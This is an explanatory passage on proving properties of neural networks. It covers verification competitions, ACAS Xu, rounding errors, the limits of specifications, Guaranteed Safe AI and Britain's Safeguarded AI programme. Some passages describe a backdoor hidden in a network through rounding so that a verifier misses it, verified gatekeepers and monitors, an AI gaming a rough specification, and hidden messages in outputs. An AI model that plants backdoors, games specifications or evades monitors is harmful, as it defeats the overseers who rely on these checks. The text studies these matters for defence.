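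The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the original network may still give a different answer after a tiny change to the image. A carmaker that wants the guarantee must therefore install the smoothed version. With 1,000 copies per image and ten images a second, the car would have to run the network 10,000 times a second. With fewer copies, it would be more likely to miss the label that the full vote would have chosen.

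## What has been proved about real networks, and what the proofs leave out

Researchers have proved properties of networks with up to 138 million parameters (weights and biases). Some networks they study advise aircraft or steer simulated vehicles. But most proofs cover small sets of inputs. They also usually treat the network as an exact mathematical function, which the running program only approximates.

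### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a system that tells drones which way to turn to avoid other aircraft. An early design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, too big for many aircraft computers, so researchers at Stanford University trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both. Its five outputs are scores for turning weakly or strongly to the left or right and for "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The drone follows the advice with the lowest score. The system selects one of the 45 networks based on the previous advice and how soon the two aircraft will lose their vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters.

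In 2017, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. One property is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer. Reluplex proved this for 42 networks in about eight hours in total, but only for high speeds and distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet. Some other proofs took longer, including one of about 50 hours for a single network, and a few runs never finished. Another property is that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score of the five when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex found inputs for which 35 of 36 networks violated it.

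Verifiers now answer such questions much faster. Kaulen and colleagues report that in the 2025 verification competition, each tool had 116 seconds to check each of 186 pairs of a property and a network. Three tools settled all 186, some in under two seconds, and found that the property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47.

None of these properties guarantees that the drone avoids a collision. Each concerns one piece of advice, while an encounter involves a series, and every turn changes the next inputs. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran (2022) studied whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They started from collisions and worked backwards to the positions that could have led to them, grouping similar positions to keep the number manageable. They made assumptions that favoured the networks, namely perfect sensors, a drone that follows advice at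 once and an intruder that flies straight, but still found encounters that end in a collision. The networks are research prototypes, so the result doesn't apply to the collision-avoidance equipment now in service.

### The 2025 verification competition

Eight teams entered the 2025 competition and one withdrew. The organisers accepted 25 sets of questions, and the main track used the 16 that at least half the teams had voted for. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits in a set could total at most six hours. The tools ran on rented computers of equal cost, and the teams fixed their settings before they saw the final questions.

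A tool received 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, received none for no answer, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. One mistake therefore cancelled fifteen correct answers, so a guess raised the expected score only if it had a better than 93.75% chance of being right.

The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, settled 95% of the questions in the main track (2,575 of 2,699). It settled every question in 12 of the track's 16 sets and 99% in a set about tiny camera movements. In the other three sets, all about image classifiers, it settled 87.5%, 85% and 64.5%. In the nine additional sets, it settled between 62.5% and 100% of the questions. The table shows its results for some of the 25 sets.

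| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 39 | 23 | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 43 | 95.6% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
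| Photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 100% |

A verifier can settle a question by finding a counterexample, which shows that the network fails. All 43 answers about traffic signs were counterexamples. In each case, the verifier found a limited change to a picture that makes the network misread the sign.

The percentages also depend on which questions the proposers kept. For the two sets of photographs and the vision transformers, the alpha-beta-CROWN team removed pictures that a simpler method could settle. For the transformers, it also removed pictures on which an attack had succeeded. The 62.5% is therefore a share of hard cases, and the share for ordinary pictures could be quite different. The same team proposed several other sets, which may have favoured its tool, although the other teams also voted on which sets to include in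 the main track.

The 2026 competition was to follow similar procedures, with results due in Lisbon that July, as Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced.

### What the verifiers proved about the largest networks

The largest network in the 2025 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. Some of the 18 questions about it allowed only one pixel of a photograph to change, while others allowed all 150,528 numbers to change. The tool nnenum settled 15 of the 18 without a graphics processor. The competition report doesn't give the size of the changes, which matters at least as much as the size of the network because small changes leave few units undecided. Each proof also covers only one photograph and the allowed changes to it.

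The number of parameters alone is a poor predictor of how hard a proof will be. The networks in one set had 17,000 to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and many of the weights were zero. Five tools settled all 32 questions about them. For another set, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen rewrote existing networks so that they computed the same function with more undecided units. On this set, alpha-beta-CROWN settled 78% of the questions and nnenum only 11%. Some of the rewritten networks came from ACAS Xu, and nnenum had settled every question about the originals.

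Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, are harder to verify because they multiply quantities that all depend on the input. The two vision transformers in the competition had two and three layers. Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard operation with another. The networks classify about 60% and 62% of unaltered photographs correctly, in a task with ten classes. The property allowed each pixel value to change by one step out of 255, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved it for 125 of 200 photographs. The smallest of the original vision transformers, from 2020, has about 86 million parameters, more than a thousand times as many as these networks.

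Language models are larger still. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion. That is more than 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and about 13 million times as many as the vision transformers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their newest models. Nobody is close to proving the kind of property that verifiers prove for small image classifiers for a language model of this size.

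### A chatbot filter and a maintenance network

One set of questions in the competition does concern language, but it avoids the problem of size by verifying only a small network that works on a language model's output. Marco Casadio and colleagues proposed two such networks as filters for chatbots. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other sorts medical queries to help keep chatbots from giving harmful advice.

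Casadio and colleagues produced several versions of each sentence by changing letters or words and by having a language model paraphrase it. A second language model turned each version into a list of numbers (30 in the competition's networks). They used the smallest box containing all versions of a sentence as the set of inputs X, and the verifier had to prove that the filter gives the correct label everywhere in the box.

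This was true for 433 of the 1,080 boxes and false for 647, even though Casadio and colleagues had trained the filters against attacks inside such boxes. The failures may be less serious than they look, because a counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may match no sentence. A user can also phrase a question in a way that falls outside the box, where the proof does not apply. Neither the proofs nor the counterexamples cover the language model that turns the sentence into numbers.

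Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, proposed networks that estimate how long a mechanical part, such as a bearing, will last. The networks read a series of sensor measurements, and airlines could use the estimates to replace parts when they wear out instead of on a fixed schedule. The company asked for three kinds of property:

- The estimate should stay stable when between 2 and 16 of the readings change by 5% to 40%.
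- When certain readings shift by 5% to 20%, the estimate should move in the expected direction.
- If the readings lie in certain ranges, the estimate should lie in a range that engineers consider plausible.

Six of the seven tools settled all 62 properties and found that 39 hold and 23 do not. Engineers can examine the counterexamples, which are readings that cause an implausible estimate, and retrain the network. But the proofs don't show that the estimates are accurate. A network could have all 62 properties and still be wrong about a bearing by hundreds of hours, because none of the properties depends on when real bearings failed.

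### Networks that steer a physical system

A separate competition, ARCH, covers the problem Bak and Tran studied, in which a network's output changes its next input. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools did on 12 simulated systems, including a car, a drone and a spacecraft.

The tools start with a set of possible positions and speeds. They compute every command the network could give for that set and then use the equations of motion to find everywhere the machine could be a fraction of a second later. The result becomes the starting set for the next step. Each step slightly overestimates the set, and the overestimates accumulate.

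In one task, a network with five layers of 20 units controls the speed of a car on a motorway. The car is travelling at about 30 metres a second, 79 to 100 metres behind another car, when the car in front suddenly brakes. The gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved that it does for the next five seconds, and none needed more than 3.2 seconds of computing time.

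A quadrotor drone was harder to verify. Its network has to bring it to a height of about one metre within five seconds, from a range of starting positions and speeds. CORA proved this in 33 seconds, but CROWN-Reach, which builds on the methods of alpha-beta-CROWN, had to split the starting range into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers made the starting range 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions. No tool could prove that a docking spacecraft stays below its speed limit for 40 seconds. It appears to do so in simulations, but the computed set of possible positions grows too large for a proof.

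Training can make these proofs much easier, as it does for image classifiers. Developers trained two networks of the same design to drive a robot around an obstacle, the first on single states and the second on sets of states. The proof took CORA 412 seconds for the first network and 2.3 seconds for the second.

The competition also includes a system related to ACAS Xu that advises a pilot to climb or descend. In the test encounter, the pilot is descending towards another aircraft about 130 feet below, and the two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart in height for ten seconds. The pilot has some freedom in how strongly to follow the advice.

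| Initial descent, feet per second | Pilot always accelerates moderately | Pilot always makes the worst allowed choice |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved safe | Proved safe |
| 22.5 | Proved safe | Violation found |
| 25.5 | Violation found | Violation found |
| 28.5 | Violation found | Violation found |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight results. The aircraft in a violation are still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally, so a violation here is not a collision or even a near miss. The results show where the system does and doesn't keep its margin, which may be more useful to a designer than a single yes or no. They also depend on an assumption about the pilot that could not come from any analysis of the network.

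The controllers in this competition have at most a thousand units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The tools settled almost exactly the same questions as in 2025, although some were faster. A proof applies only to the system that the equations describe. For example, one task is to swing a pendulum into a safe range and keep it there. Three tools proved that the network succeeds when it updates its command 20 times a second. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a network that adjusts its command continuously, and under that assumption the same network fails.

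### Rounding and the code that runs

A small example of how rounding can undermine a proof comes from Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. Some networks use the function x/(|x| + 1), which always rises as x rises. On a computer with 32-bit numbers, it sometimes falls:

| x | Computed value |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286 | 0.93749994 |

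Adding 1 to the second number gives a sum just above 16, where 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below 16. The computer rounds the sum up, divides by a number that is slightly too large, and gets a smaller result. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would prove that the function never decreases, which is false for the program.

Manino and colleagues checked 58 basic properties of mathematical functions such as the sine and the square root on every possible 32-bit input, and 16 of them failed. But errors this small matter only when a property holds by a very narrow margin. The heater network's power never exceeds 0.5 and its limit is 0.6, so an error of a millionth would be harmless. When Manino and colleagues translated competition questions into C, a common programming language, the known counterexamples still worked for 206 of 208 properties. They couldn't check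 the proofs this way, because a proof covers too many inputs to run.

Rounding can hide much larger errors if somebody deliberately exploits it. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) built networks in which some numbers are so large that smaller ones vanish when the computer adds them. They used this to hide a backdoor, a trigger that makes a network give an answer of the attacker's choosing, and a leading verifier failed to detect it. Such a network is unlikely to arise by accident, but a company that buys a network from a supplier can't rule out deliberate tampering. Adding tiny random changes to the weights defeats this particular trick.

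An obvious solution is to verify the code itself. Software verifiers can already reason about C programs and account for rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small programs, ranging from single functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program came with a property already known to be true or false, and about half of the properties were true. The verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

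On average, the verifiers gave the right answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3% and no answer for the rest, so about one in five of the answers they gave was wrong. They couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time, and giving them explicit code for the mathematical functions hardly helped. Results varied widely between tools, and the main comparison used versions from 2024. Most of the tools had improved dramatically in the year after Manino and colleagues released a first, smaller set of programs. For now, engineers have to choose between tools that handle large networks but mostly ignore rounding and tools that model rounding but handle only tiny networks.

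A network's output can also vary with the chip and program library it runs on, because they may add the same numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. Companies often convert a trained network to shorter numbers, such as 8-bit ones, to make it run faster, and the converted network needs its own proof.

### When verifiers are wrong

The judges of the 2025 competition ran into the hardware problem when some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the tools twice. The strict scoring accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property on the judges' machine with no tolerance, while the other allowed a tolerance of one millionth. The table shows the number of wrong answers in the main track, including any counterexamples that a tool claimed but didn't supply.

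| Tool | Strict scoring | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

SobolBox is the least surprising case, because it looks for counterexamples by sampling inputs and reports a property as true if the samples give enough confidence that there are none. Its developer describes these answers as unsound. NNV's 19 errors all concern the photographs in 100 classes. It reported 190 of the 200 properties as true and none as false, although other tools found counterexamples for 29. The errors probably come from NNV's method for large networks, which uses conformal prediction and gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

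The errors by NeuralSAT and CORA are more worrying, because both tools are supposed to be sound. Most of these errors come from a set of 50 false properties with hard-to-find counterexamples, which the alpha-beta-CROWN team designed to expose bugs. NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as proved, and CORA reported 18. The strict scoring gave them points for these answers because the judges did not use the known answers. Kaulen and colleagues plan to use them in future. The winning tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team had designed the test.

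Across the main track, alpha-beta-CROWN claimed 1,493 proofs, and nobody found an error in any of them. If every error would have been found, the same calculation as for a test without failures would put the rate of false proofs below about one in 500. But a false proof is found only if another tool finds a counterexample, so the true rate could be higher. Even a rate of one in 500 would be weak support for a claim that a system fails less than once in a billion hours.

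### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier is too complicated to be proved correct in full, but it can record its proof for a much simpler program to check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works. The verifier records every case and, for each one, a list of multipliers. The checker first confirms that the cases cover every possibility. Then, for each case, it multiplies the conditions by their multipliers, adds them up and confirms that the resulting condition is impossible to satisfy.

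Take the claim that the heater's power y can't reach 0.6. In the case where both units are on, the sensor reading x is at least 0.5 and the network computes y = 1 − x. Suppose y did reach 0.6. The checker would then have three conditions:

$$y \ge 0.6, \qquad x \ge 0.5, \qquad x + y = 1$$

Here the multipliers are all 1. Adding the first two conditions gives x + y ≥ 1.1, which contradicts the third. The verifier may have searched for a long time to find the multipliers, but checking them takes a few additions. Farkas' lemma, a result from linear algebra, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. A checker can also use exact fractions, so the verifier's rounding errors no longer matter. But the checker is checking a proof about the mathematical network, so it can't detect a difference between that network and the code in the vehicle.

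The main practical problem is the size of the proofs. Besides the cases, the verifier records many intermediate results, such as a narrower range for some unit, before it is clear whether the proof will need them. Isac and colleagues trace which of these results the final contradictions depend on and delete the rest. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the set of questions, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. It also made the verifier 7% to 20% slower.

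Few verifiers can produce checkable proofs so far. Isac and colleagues' approach relies on solving linear programs, while the fastest tools use graphics processors to compute bounds. Kaulen and colleagues list a long-term goal for the competition of requiring a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds.

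## Whether the task of a learned system can be specified

Every network property proved so far was one that somebody could write down, such as the limit on the heater's power. Critics of learned software argue that the tasks people give to networks have no such description. On this view, engineers use a network to recognise pedestrians because they can't write the rule for doing so, and without that rule they have no specification to prove the network against.

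People often can't say how to find an answer but can easily say what counts as a correct one. Nobody knows a fast way to split a 600-digit number into its prime factors, but a correct answer is a list of primes whose product is that number. Similarly, planning good delivery routes is hard, but it is easy to specify that a network's plan must deliver every parcel and overload no van. The argument that a learned system's task can't be specified holds only for tasks where the correct answer itself is hard to define.

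Another gap, according to the website Logical Hacking, is that certification standards for railways and computer security usually rely on readable code, which a network lacks. A verifier doesn't need readable code because it calculates directly with the weights, but it still needs a specification.

### A formula, a photograph and a question

Suppose a network estimates how far a car travels while braking. At v metres per second, a car that slows by 7 metres per second every second needs v²/14 metres. An engineer can require that, for every speed from 0 to 40 metres per second,

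$$\frac{v^2}{14} \;\le\; f(v) \;\le\; \frac{v^2}{14} + 0.5$$

The graph of a ReLU network with one input is made of straight pieces. If the pieces join at points on the true curve every 5 metres per second, each piece lies above the curve by at most 5²/56, or about 0.45 metres. The network therefore meets the specification at every speed, and the specification covers the whole task. Similarly, engineers could require the advice of the larger ACAS Xu networks to match the table they imitate wherever one option is clearly best. As with the altimeters, such a proof doesn't show that the formula or table is right, and on ice a car may need seven times the distance the formula gives.

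Nobody has a comparable formula for identifying pedestrians from camera pixels. The correct answer depends on what stood in front of the camera, and the pixels don't always determine that. A life-size figure in a bus advertisement can look almost the same as a real person. A definition based on body shape fails for someone under an umbrella or half hidden by a van. Labelled photographs give the right answer only for those photographs. In the verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues accept properties stated as conditions on a network's input and output numbers, and nobody knows how to define "pedestrian" with such conditions.

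Some questions in ordinary language, such as "What is 17 times 24?", have answers that are easy to check. But *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses a harder case, the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Advice to take ibuprofen helps most people with a headache but can injure someone with a stomach ulcer, so a specification would have to include a great many facts about the world. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Engineers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read beliefs out of a large network.

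Truthfulness seems easier to define. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. They show that a system people trust to be accurate can't match human reasoning on every question. As a simplified example, suppose someone asks the system, "Will you answer no to this question?" Both "yes" and "no" would be false, so an accurate system must decline. A person who trusts the system can work this out and knows that the correct answer is no. Such questions are contrived, and the result matters little for a chatbot that explains train timetables. But it rules out an attractive specification, which would require a system to be accurate, trusted and at least as capable as a person on every question.

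### What robustness leaves out

Robustness is popular with researchers partly because they can require that a label stay the same when an image changes slightly without having to define a pedestrian. But a network that answers "no pedestrian" to every picture is perfectly robust, and a verifier could prove this quickly. Proving that the labels are also correct requires a person to supply the right label for each photograph.

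Too much robustness can even guarantee a mistake. Suppose a distant pedestrian's coat at dusk differs from the road behind it by four steps of brightness out of 255. Photographs with and without the pedestrian then differ by at most four steps at any pixel. A network that is robust to four-step changes around either photograph must give both the same label, so it mislabels one of them.

Realistic changes are also much larger than the ones in most proofs. A simple model of fog mixes each pixel with the brightness of the fog:

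$$\text{new value} = t \times \text{old value} + (1-t) \times \text{fog}$$

If the fog has a brightness of 200 and t is 0.7, a dark coat goes from 40 to 88, a change of 48 steps. The proofs for small photographs allowed changes of only two or eight. Letting each pixel change independently by up to 48 steps would not help, because the set would include many pictures that no fog could produce, including some in which the pedestrian is invisible.

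Engineers can make t the input instead. All the foggy versions of one photograph then depend on a single number between 0.7 and 1, which makes the proof much easier. But the formula doesn't capture how real fog hides distant objects more than near ones and glows around headlights, so a proof that uses it may not hold on a foggy motorway. *Verification of neural networks*, from the French agency CEA's List institute, criticises the usual test problems for verifiers as a very specific class, far from what industrial users need.

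### Proving part of the task

Engineers can often specify parts of a task even when nobody can specify all of it. They can require monotonicity, which means that the output moves in only one direction as an input increases. For example, a higher speed must never give a shorter braking distance. They can also set output limits, such as a maximum dose per hour, or rule out particular events. ACAS Xu, for instance, must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing.

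One can judge such a list by imagining the worst network that would satisfy it. A network that estimates every braking distance as one metre is monotonic, because its estimate never falls. A dose limit high enough for an adult may allow a fatal dose for a child. A collision-avoidance network that always advises a sharp left turn never wrongly outputs "clear of conflict", but it may steer the drone into another aircraft.

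Adding properties excludes more of these networks, but some properties exclude far more than others. Monotonicity still allows dangerous underestimates of braking distance, whereas requiring the estimate to be at least v²/14 rules them all out on a dry road. Partial properties can therefore provide real safety when they describe the harm itself. Describing the harm is hardest for perception, because the harm happens in the street and the network's input is an array of pixels. A list of forbidden events also leaves out any that nobody thought of.

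### Requirements on the physical world

"Never pass a stopped school bus" is a clear rule, even though nobody can define a school bus in pixels. Engineers can write requirements for the whole car in terms of positions and speeds, without referring to the image.

One requirement is that the car must stop before it reaches a person standing in its lane. At 30 miles an hour, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes as in the earlier formula needs about 20 metres to stop. If its camera can pick out people at 50 metres, the car has 30 metres, or 2.2 seconds, in which to notice the person. At ten frames a second, the camera takes 22 frames in that time. If the car brakes on a single detection, one correct frame is enough. This requirement is precise and easier to meet than a demand for the right answer in every frame, although a car that brakes on every detection will sometimes brake unnecessarily.

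*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a spacecraft that has to grasp a piece of debris with a camera-guided robotic arm. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements, including where the gripper should touch the debris, how much force it should apply and what it must not hit. They checked the requirements partly by proof and partly while the system was running. Some requirements that looked satisfactory in simulation ran into hardware limits on a physical test rig.

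Physical requirements are difficult because they depend on the link between the person in the road and the numbers from the camera. Engineers usually make an assumption about this link, for instance that the estimated distance is always within a metre of the true one, and prove that the rest of the system is safe if the assumption holds. The assumption covers the lens, the weather and the network together, and only tests can support it. Tests cannot show that the failure rate is very low, because the samples required are too large. Engineers do at least learn from this approach exactly what they have to test.

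### Generated images in place of a camera

In *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz and colleagues at Stanford University tried to include the camera in the proof. Their example was an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network uses pictures from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it points. A simple rule then steers the aircraft back. The physical requirement is that the aircraft must stay on the runway and move towards the centre.

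The proof takes four steps.

1. The researchers collect pictures from a flight simulator, record the aircraft's position and angle for each, and shrink the pictures to 128 pixels.
2. They train a second network, the generator, to draw such a picture from the position, the angle and two extra numbers that account for other variation in the scene.
3. They connect the generator to the first network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128.
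4. For each small range of positions and angles, a verifier computes every steering command that any allowed values of the extra numbers could produce, and from these every place the aircraft could be next.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft meets the requirement for every picture the generator can draw within the allowed range. But if no training picture showed snow on the runway or the shadow of another aircraft, the generator probably can't draw them, so the proof wouldn't cover them. The researchers therefore tested what share of a sample of the simulator's pictures the generator could closely reproduce, so the guarantee still relies on statistics, but about the generator instead of the steering network. The pictures are also tiny, whereas a phone camera records about 12 million pixels, and a street contains far more variety than a runway.

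Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues analyzed a similar taxiing system without drawing pictures. They measured how often the network mistakes one position for another and used those frequencies to calculate the probability of leaving the runway. Unlike the first method, this gives a failure rate. However, the rate's accuracy depends on how representative the sample of pictures is, and the rate may be too low if mistakes in successive frames are related.

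### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this way of working to AI systems much more powerful than a taxiing controller. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification, or at least that the probability of harm does not exceed some limit.

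Suppose an AI plans the switching of a power grid. The world model predicts the load on each line under a given plan, and the specification requires the chance of an overload in the next hour to stay below one in a million. The operator carries out only plans that pass the verifier, and nobody has to understand how the AI found them. Without the world model, the specification could refer only to the AI's inputs and outputs, but whether a switching command is safe depends on its effect on the grid.

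Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible specifications by how much safety they would give if they worked.

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges assess the system |
| 2 | Ordinary language, which an AI interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties |
| 4 | Formal logic in which networks define some of the concepts |
| 5 | Parts that an AI writes and people check |
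| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for safety in a broad sense |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every situation |

Output limits and forbidden events belong to level 3. A rule such as "never drive into a pedestrian" belongs to level 4 if a trained detector decides what a pedestrian is, and it inherits the detector's mistakes. The higher levels matter more as the AI gets better at planning, because a strong planner will find the gaps in a rough specification. If a hospital measures harm by the number of complaints, an AI could lower that number by making it harder to complain.

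The world model can also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With one step per second and ε at one in a million, the chance that the model goes wrong within an hour could be as high as 1 in 280. To reach the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, ε would have to be about 1 in 3.6 trillion. It is hard to imagine an experiment that could establish so small an ε for a model of anything as messy as a street.

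### Andrew Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson published the most detailed critique of this programme. His main objection is that a proof applies to a model of the world, not to the world itself. Engineers formally verified onboard software for the Mars rover Perseverance, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original paper, replied to him and other critics with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that every guarantee depends on a model, but argues that the model doesn't have to be exact as long as it errs on the cautious side. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a proof, provided that prediction is true.

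A cautious model can rule out nearly every action. Suppose a driverless car's model allows for any pedestrian running in any direction at 3 metres per second. Most people can run that fast, and the assumption requires no theory of how they behave. Someone on the kerb two metres from the car's path could then be in front of it in 0.67 seconds. With a reaction time of half a second, the car could stop in time only if it were moving below walking pace, so it would have to crawl past everyone waiting at a kerb. A more useful model would have to predict that people usually stay on the pavement, which can be wrong.

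Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. To predict whether a new virus will harm people, he thinks, biologists would need to simulate a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann answers that a cautious test could be much simpler. It would reject any virus with a protein that might get it into a human cell. That would also block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that the full plan is beyond current capabilities. The test would not show that a piece of DNA is harmless, because DNA can carry the instructions for a toxin that bacteria produce, and a toxin doesn't need a virus to get it into a cell.

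Dickson's claim that advocates mostly expect to guarantee failure rates of 0% is unfair to the paper. As Martínez Suñé replied, the specification can itself be a limit on the probability of harm. However, a limit of one in a million is useful only if the probabilities in the world model are accurate, so Dickson's first objection still applies.

Ammann also proposes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a cautious fallback when they differ. A critic in the comments under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objects that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee, and calls the claim that useful cautious models are feasible "risible". The objection to monitoring seems mistaken, because the guarantee depends on the model. It therefore makes sense to watch for signs that the model has failed, although a monitor may detect them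 too late.

Dickson expects AI to help with proofs long before it helps with the harder work of modelling, which it may do only once it is already too dangerous. Ammann, however, expects AI assistants to help experts write models soon, much as they already help programmers. Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine they are using matches the one described in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic checks built into the hardware, which would themselves need protection against tampering.

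Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because ordinary language is too open for a formal definition of safety, and recommends it for areas such as power grids and supply chains. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. Ammann would keep people from interacting directly with a system that might do so, and release only verified results. To prevent hidden messages in those results, the verifier could also require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline. This would restrict the AI severely, because few useful tasks have exactly one correct answer.

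### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, launched a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to try the approach in practice. David Dalrymple, who led it, wanted to show that AI could work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would develop methods for such guarantees.

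The plan changed in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled the part of the programme meant to train specialised AI models, because general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The existing projects on physical systems will continue to their scheduled end, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. The team on one of these projects has interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

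Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who stays on as an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The £18 million originally meant for training models now pays for open-source tools that AI agents can use to write models and proofs. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. By late 2026, ARIA was also putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI – Cybersecurity* lists a further call offering £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with a cut-off of 31 October 2026.

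ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure to write specifications. But the programme has moved to an area where specifications are easier to write. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall, a program that decides which data may pass between two networks. Its specification only has to describe data, so nobody needs to model a virus or a pedestrian. A verified firewall would be valuable, but it wouldn't show much about whether the original proposal can work for a hospital or a road. Ammann still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices. She expects that as AI takes over more of the proof work, people will have to concentrate on checking the specifications and the assumptions around them.

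### What a specification for a language model can state today

Nobody can yet specify what makes a language model helpful and harmless in general. But engineers can specify narrower requirements for a system that contains one, and in several cases they can guarantee that the system meets them.

| Requirement | How engineers can support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The output is a valid prescription form with a dose between 0 and 50 mg | Software blocks any continuation that breaks the format | Whether the patient needs that dose |
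| The agent changes files in only one folder | The operating system refuses other changes | What the agent does inside the folder |
| Patient records never go to an outside address | Software tracks the records and blocks the transfer | What staff do with the records |
| Every program comes with a proof that it meets its specification | A separate program checks the proof | Whether the specification is right |
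| Judges would find at most 1 answer in 1,000 harmful | Judges find no harmful answer in a test of 3,000 | Different questions and mistakes by the judges |

The first requirement can be guaranteed because a language model produces its output piece by piece, assigning a probability to every possible next piece. Software can remove the pieces that would make a valid form impossible and let the model choose among the rest. The guarantee then holds whatever the model's weights are, provided the software is correct and the model finishes the form. The same is true of the guarantees about the folder, the patient records and the proofs, because ordinary code outside the model enforces each rule.

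Only the last row concerns whether answers in ordinary language do harm. It is a statistical claim that testing can support at moderate failure rates. It relies on the judges' opinion instead of defining harm, which puts it at level 1 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. Like any test result, it no longer applies once the mix of questions changes, for instance when a user deliberately searches for a question that produces a harmful answer.

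## Placing a learned component under a verified safety monitor

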